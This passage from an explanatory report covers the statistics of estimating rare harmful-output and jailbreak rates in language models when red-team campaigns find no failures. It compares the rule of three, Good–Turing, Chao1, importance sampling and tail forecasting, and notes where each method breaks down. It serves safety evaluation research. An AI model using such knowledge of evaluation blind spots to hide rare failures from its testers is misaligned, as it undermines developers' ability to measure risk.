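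When failures are very rare, making campaigns more discriminating also helps more than adding prompts. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark. This limit assumes roughly independent trials, and Kaur thinks the most important open question about it is how adaptive attacks scale for rare harms.

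Few published results allow these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how correlated the trials were.

### When users' prompts differ from the tested ones

Finding no failures on one set of prompts doesn't by itself put an upper bound on the failure rate on another. Suppose a model fails only when a request is in Zulu, and the test set is entirely in English. The red team will find no failures no matter how many prompts it uses, yet the failure rate on Zulu requests could be anything up to 100%.

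Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar text, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The test sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, as expected of prompts that request harmful help, but the comparison doesn't show whether they represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks creating one should take priority over enlarging the existing test sets.

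### What other estimates give when nothing has been found

Several other methods estimate risks that a test hasn't yet revealed. They estimate different quantities, and some need at least a few failures to produce a useful result.

| Method | What it estimates | Result when nothing has been found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Highest plausible failure rate under the tested prompts | About 3/*n* |
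| Good–Turing | Chance that the next observation is of a new kind | Zero, unless kinds of harmless behaviour count too |
| Chao1 | Minimum number of kinds that exist | Zero |
| Importance sampling | Probability of one specified rare output | Zero, unless a search finds an input that triggers it |
| Activation extrapolation | The same probability | Can be above zero |
| Tail forecasting | Highest failure probability among many future queries | Works if the tested queries have measurable failure probabilities |

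The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Alan Turing developed it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. If a red team classifies 500 successful attacks and finds 30 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new kind is 12/500, or 2.4%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the formula on 2,000 simulated cipher keys. The estimated chance of a new key was 40.1%, and the measured share of new keys among the next 1,000 messages was 41.2%.

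Chao1 estimates how many kinds remain undiscovered. Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, derive it from the Good–Turing method. In the example, the undiscovered kinds together account for about 2.4% of successful attacks. A similar calculation shows that each kind seen once accounts for about 0.2% on average. The undiscovered kinds should be rarer still, so there must be at least 2.4/0.2 = 12 of them. In general, if *f*₁ kinds appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice,

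undiscovered kinds ≥ [(*n* − 1)/*n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If no kind appeared exactly twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. The estimate is close to the true number only if the undiscovered kinds are about as common as those seen once; otherwise it is a minimum. In the Fuzzing Book's test on a program that reads web pages, 200,000 random inputs revealed 61 patterns of program behaviour, and Chao1 estimated a total of 65.5. After another 200,000 inputs, the number found had reached 67.

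If the red team has found no failures, both *f*₁ and *f*₂ are zero, and Chao1 gives a minimum of zero kinds of failure. That minimum is true of every system, so it provides no information about safety. The Good–Turing formula is undefined because it divides by the number of successful attacks, which is zero. If every attempt counts as an observation, with "no failure" as one of the kinds, the formula gives an estimate of zero. But by the rule of three, the chance of a failure on the next attempt could still be as high as 3/*n*.

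More sophisticated versions of Good–Turing don't solve this. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) derive an estimator with far less bias, but its variance is too high for practical use. When every observation is of the same kind, it gives a probability of 1 if the number of observations is odd and −1 if it is even. Lee and Böhme therefore use a search algorithm to find estimators that balance bias and variance better. When there were at least as many observations as kinds, these estimators had a smaller mean squared error than Good–Turing in over 96% of runs, but they too rely on how often the observed kinds appeared.

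Software testers who have found no bugs can still use Good–Turing by counting harmless behaviour as well. This method grew out of *STADS* (2018), which treats testing a program as a search for new species, such as the different paths the program takes through its code. The first input that exposes a bug would count as a new species, so the chance of finding a bug next can't exceed the chance of finding any new species. For a language model, the species could be kinds of response. If 1,000 independent conversations produced no harmful responses, and 40 kinds of response appeared exactly once, the estimated upper limit on the chance of a harmful response next would be 4%.

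The rule of three gives a much lower limit of 0.3% for the same 1,000 conversations. The species argument is more promising when attempts aren't independent, as in greybox fuzzing, where a program chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, testers can't directly estimate the remaining risk of such a campaign, but the chance of reaching new code is an upper bound on it. An adaptive red team is in a similar position. To use this bound, it would have to define kinds of response finely enough for new ones to keep appearing, because a coarse definition would soon give an estimate of zero.

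### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Random sampling can't measure a probability much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the estimate will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. They tested alternatives to random sampling on three very small language models, estimating how often random inputs would make the model choose a particular next token. The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

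Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a triggering input 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence of it counts as 1/1,000. This is like red teaming with a record of how unusual each successful prompt is, and as with red teaming, the estimate is zero if the search never finds a triggering input.

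The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that triggers the rare output. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the output. The best version splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns *n* records into *n*² artificial ones. This can give an estimate above zero even if no real input triggered the output. But it assumes the two parts are independent, and in these experiments it was less accurate than importance sampling.

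Newer work has changed that comparison somewhat. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest outputs. The earlier evaluation had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu introduce a scoring method that can handle zeros and an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The algorithm keeps the samples that come closest to the event, generates variations on them, and repeats.

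When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator was more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. Activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more, because its estimates tend to be too high. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs, so neither shows that these methods could estimate how likely a leading model is to give instructions for a weapon.

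Splitting also needs a way to measure how close a harmless response is to a harmful one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is difficult. The ideal score for an unfinished response is the probability that it will end in the failure, but at the start of the response, that is the probability the researchers want to estimate. Training a model to predict the score requires examples of failures, and if the probability is one in a million, ordinary sampling yields only about one per million attempts.

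*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples instead. Inside Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful content, it measures how close a conversation is to known jailbreaks. Its estimates of the jailbreak rate were within 2.6% of reference values on average when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be larger. A red team that has never found the failure has no examples for this measurement.

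The method's statistical guarantee also doesn't support a claim that risk is low. Such a claim needs an upper bound on the failure rate, as Huang, who also worked on SCARCE, points out. The guarantee provides a lower bound, because it limits how far the estimate is likely to be above the true probability.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a different method that can work even if no tested query has produced a harmful response. For each query, the researchers calculate the probability of a specific harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities. They convert each probability *P* to a score, −log(−log *P*). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability among many more queries. In 86% of the misuse tests, the forecast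 from 900 queries was within a factor of ten of the true value for 90,000.

A specific output is only one of many ways to give the same harmful information, so the researchers also tried estimating each query's probability by sampling responses. This requires some detections. When fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful response after 100 samples each, they increased the number to 500. If every count is still zero, there are no scores to fit a line to. SABER also needs some successes to fit its beta distribution.

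*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a simpler formula for the same kind of forecast. If a share *F* of queries have a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. If *F* is 99.9% and there are 1,000 new queries, this chance is 63%. But if none of the tested queries exceeds the threshold, the observed *F* is 100% and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. A forecaster then has to assume a shape for the distribution beyond the data, as the straight-line method does.

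*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also didn't test how well its forecasts hold up when attackers adapt their queries to the model.
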